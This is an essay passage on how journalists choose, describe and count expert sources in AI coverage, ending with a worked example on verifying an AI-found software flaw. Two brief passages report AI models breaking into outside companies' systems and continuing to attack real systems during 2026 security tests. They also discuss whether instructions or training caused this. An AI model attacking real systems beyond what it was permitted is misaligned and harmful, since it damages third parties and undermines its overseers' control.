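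Zeteo, for example, could have described Jacob Coxon as someone "who spent three years training AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic" instead of as an "AI expert". That description is only 11 words long and gives readers a fair idea of what he is in a position to know.

Nobody has tested whether such descriptions change what readers believe about AI, and related experiments on who delivers a message aren't encouraging. The descriptions may do more good before publication, because a reporter who has to write "who studies discrimination in hiring software" beside a quotation about cyberattacks will probably notice the mismatch.

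Disclosing an expert's ties takes up space in a story, and finding out who funds a laboratory can take longer than the interview. Mentioning a small grant may also unfairly suggest that the funder bought the expert's opinion. A reasonable limit is to disclose only ties to people or organizations that stand to gain or lose from the answer.

### Counting who gets quoted

Editors who suspect that they rely too heavily on companies can count their sources. The Imperial researchers did something similar for the BBC Trust. Three quarters of the BBC's broadcast news items about research covered work for which the research institution had issued a press release. Two thirds of the items were based on a publication, but the BBC named the publication in only a third of those.

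A useful count of the speakers in AI stories would record each speaker's field and employer, the claim they addressed, and whether the reporter quoted them for an expert opinion or because they were part of the news. Without the last item, the count would mix these two kinds of speaker, as Barakat's does.

Small counts vary a lot. Suppose a newsroom quotes 100 people on AI every quarter and companies usually supply 30 of them. If each choice were independent, the companies' share could easily change by up to about 13 percentage points between quarters by chance. A big product launch or lawsuit would add to that variation.

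A count of the experts quoted can also become a target. An editor who needs more academics can add a quote from a professor to the last paragraph, which improves the count but hardly changes the story.

### Specialists supplied on deadline

Reporters often quote the wrong expert because the right one didn't call back in time. Science media centres address this by collecting scientists' comments and offering them to the press. Britain's Science Media Centre, founded in 2002, publishes briefings and rapid reactions. Its *expert reaction to BBC Trust review of science*, for instance, includes a comment from the director of the Wellcome Trust, a research charity, who called Jones's report excellent.

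Critics say such centres also steer coverage, because whoever collects the comments decides which stories deserve a reaction and which specialists to ask. A reporter in a hurry may print those comments without calling anyone else. The British centre also tries to influence how the press covers science. It complained to the MPs about "journalistic balance" that implied experts were divided when they were not, and the BBC's 2018 note ends with the centre's list of common misconceptions about climate change.

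The Science Media Centre (2026) made the case for the BBC's specialist science, health and environment correspondents, calling them allies in the fight against misinformation. Specialists probably do find better sources than general reporters. However, the Imperial researchers found that contributors cautioned about scientific claims least often in news items by science correspondents. Those correspondents may have chosen sounder research, which needed fewer cautions, or come to trust scientists too readily.

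The centre's advice on climate change was sound because climate scientists largely agreed. AI experts agree less, so a centre would have more power over AI coverage. If it listed many machine learning professors and few security specialists, the professors would be the ones explaining computer break-ins. A reporter can limit the problem by phoning the scientist who supplied a ready-made comment and asking what else they have worked on. The call uses some of the time the centre saved, but without the centre, a reporter on deadline may have only the company's press release to quote.

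### Advice written for AI reporters

The best-known advice on covering AI is Kapoor and Narayanan's *A checklist of eighteen pitfalls in AI journalism* (2022). They based the checklist on more than 50 articles from five outlets, including the *New York Times*, CNN and the *Financial Times* (*Eighteen pitfalls to beware of in AI journalism*). Four of the pitfalls concern sources: reporters treat company staff as neutral, reuse publicists' wording, leave limitations to the end of a story, and portray the people who explain those limitations as "skeptics" who can't see the technology's promise.

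A 2019 *New York Times* feature about Bakpax, a product for marking schoolwork, relied almost entirely on company spokespeople. Bakpax shut down in 2022. In a CNN story about a study of AI in medical diagnosis, the reporter quoted an expert who said the real news was how poorly researchers evaluated these systems, but the quotation came near the end, and the headline was about AI matching specialists. Counting sources would not have revealed that problem.

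The checklist doesn't show how common these faults are, because Kapoor and Narayanan don't report how often each one appeared. Some of their technical advice is also out of date. They warned against describing AI systems as acting independently of human supervision, which made sense for marking software in 2022. A reporter who followed that advice in 2026 would have struggled to describe Claude models breaking into outside companies' systems. Their advice about sources has lasted better because it doesn't depend on what AI can do.

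Educators have taken up the checklist. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *AI and Responsible Journalism Toolkit* lists it, and a handbook for journalism teachers, *Reporting Artificial Intelligence*, reprints it. But nobody seems to have checked whether reporters who use it choose different sources. *AI is Changing Science* (Cutts, 2026) advises science reporters that knowing their beat well can help them cut through hype. This advice supports giving a story about AI in hospitals to the health correspondent, who already knows which doctors to call.

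Fermiano and Goerg surveyed 90 journalists in 32 countries and interviewed 12 specialists in AI and related subjects for *From Hype to Reality*, a 2025 study for the Pulitzer Center, a nonprofit that supports journalism. Of the journalists, 34% said difficulty reaching data or sources was a barrier to in-depth reporting, 38% wanted introductions to experts, and 60% wanted training in basic AI concepts. The journalists volunteered for the survey and only half had ever written about AI, so the percentages may not apply to reporters in general.

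One of the specialists said that reporters who felt they ought to be sceptical, but didn't know why, would phone an independent expert and ask, "Can you just quickly tell me why this thing is bad?" The specialist thought this was the same shallow reporting in another form. A reporter would do better to ask which of the company's claims the expert has been able to check.

### Who pays for the reporting

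In the same survey, 56% of the journalists wanted financial support for in-depth projects. Philanthropies can provide it, but critics worry that funders will get more coverage of the harms they already care about. Supporters argue that a long investigation of a hiring tool may never happen without this funding, and that companies spend heavily on their own publicity.

The Pulitzer Center's work offers some evidence for both sides. Its AI Accountability Network supports reporting that few newsrooms could afford, and it openly aims to "raise awareness and inspire action". Fermiano and Goerg list a focus on existential risk that overshadows bias and privacy among the misconceptions that the Center's interviewees saw in journalists. A philanthropy worried about extinction might instead teach reporters that a focus on bias and privacy overshadows existential risk.

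Fermiano and Goerg also searched news archives to see whether reporters neglect accountability. Compared with their baseline of stories mentioning "Gaza", they found 17% fewer stories matching "AI" and "technology" and 95% fewer matching "AI" and "bias", or about one bias story for every 17 technology stories. This is weak evidence that accountability stories are scarce, because "technology" appears in stories about almost everything and a reporter can describe a wrongful arrest without using the word "bias".

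Editors can apply the BBC's test to funders as well as speakers, telling readers who paid for a story if not knowing would mislead them. They can also refuse funders any say over sources or text. Under both rules, a funder can still influence the choice of subject by supporting reporters who already share its concerns. A newsroom that counted its sources could at least compare the counts for funded and unfunded stories on the same subject.

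### A software flaw, claim by claim

Suppose a company announces that its AI model, working without human help, has found a serious flaw in a free program that hospitals use to exchange scans. The company adds that older tools would have missed the flaw and that the model is too dangerous to release. The announcement contains five claims, and no single person is likely to be the best judge of them all, but a reporter in a hurry might ask one "AI expert" about every claim.

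| Claim | Whom to ask | Description in the story |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The flaw is real | The program's maintainer | "who has maintained the program since 2018 and has confirmed the flaw" |
| It is serious | A security specialist who defends hospital networks | "who runs computer security for nine hospitals that use the program" |
| The model found it without help | A machine learning researcher who tests AI agents | "a university researcher who tests AI models' hacking skills, has read the company's logs and gets free computing from a rival" |
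| Older tools would have missed it | A specialist in automated bug-finding | "whose firm sells conventional bug-finding tools" |
| The model is too dangerous to release | An AI safety researcher who studies misuse | "who studies AI misuse at a charity that campaigns for stricter rules" |

The five descriptions take 62 words, about a tenth of a 600-word story. Three of them reveal an interest that might colour the speaker's answer. That doesn't disqualify those speakers, because the person who sells bug-finding tools is also likely to know what those tools can find.

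The reporter should phone the maintainer first, because the other claims hardly matter if the flaw isn't real. The hospital specialist comes next, since a flaw that an attacker can use only from inside a locked server room is much less urgent than one that works over the internet. If there is no time for more calls, the reporter can attribute the third claim to the company and say that no outsider has checked it. The fourth and fifth claims can wait for a later story.

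The story should also quote the company's own engineers, because they know what instructions the model had and how many attempts it made. They should say how many flaws the model reported and how many were real. If the model sent maintainers 400 reports and 12 were right, the company could truthfully announce 12 new flaws even though 97% of the reports were wrong. None of the five claims requires an AI ethics researcher, though a story about the volunteers who had to sort through the 388 false reports might.

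### When no field has the answer

Matching claims to fields works for the software flaw because security specialists agree on what a working attack is. It is much harder to do for a new question, such as whether the instructions or the training made Claude models keep attacking real systems in the 2026 security tests. Researchers in machine learning and AI safety have no agreed test to decide between the two explanations.

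Most of the rules are little help here. Ellerton advises identifying the field first, but there are two candidate fields. A media centre would supply whichever specialists it knew. A survey would collect guesses, and reporting them as a percentage would make them look like findings. An editor can't work out the right mix of experts from a count of past quotations.

Describing the speakers is still useful, but the most important detail is whether a speaker has seen the full records. A company employee who has read them may know more than a famous professor who hasn't, even though the employee has a stake in the answer. The reporter can also replace the usual statement about where experts stand with one saying that researchers haven't yet agreed on how to settle the question.

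Ellerton also says that when an issue is genuinely controversial, both sides share the burden of proof. A reporter can ask a researcher on each side what evidence would change their mind, as Schipani advised. The researcher who blames the instructions should expect the models to stop if testers tell them that some systems may be real, while the one who blames training might expect them to carry on. Two predictions make a less satisfying story than a confident quotation, and some editors will want an answer by deadline, but the reporter can print both and call the researchers again when somebody has run the test.
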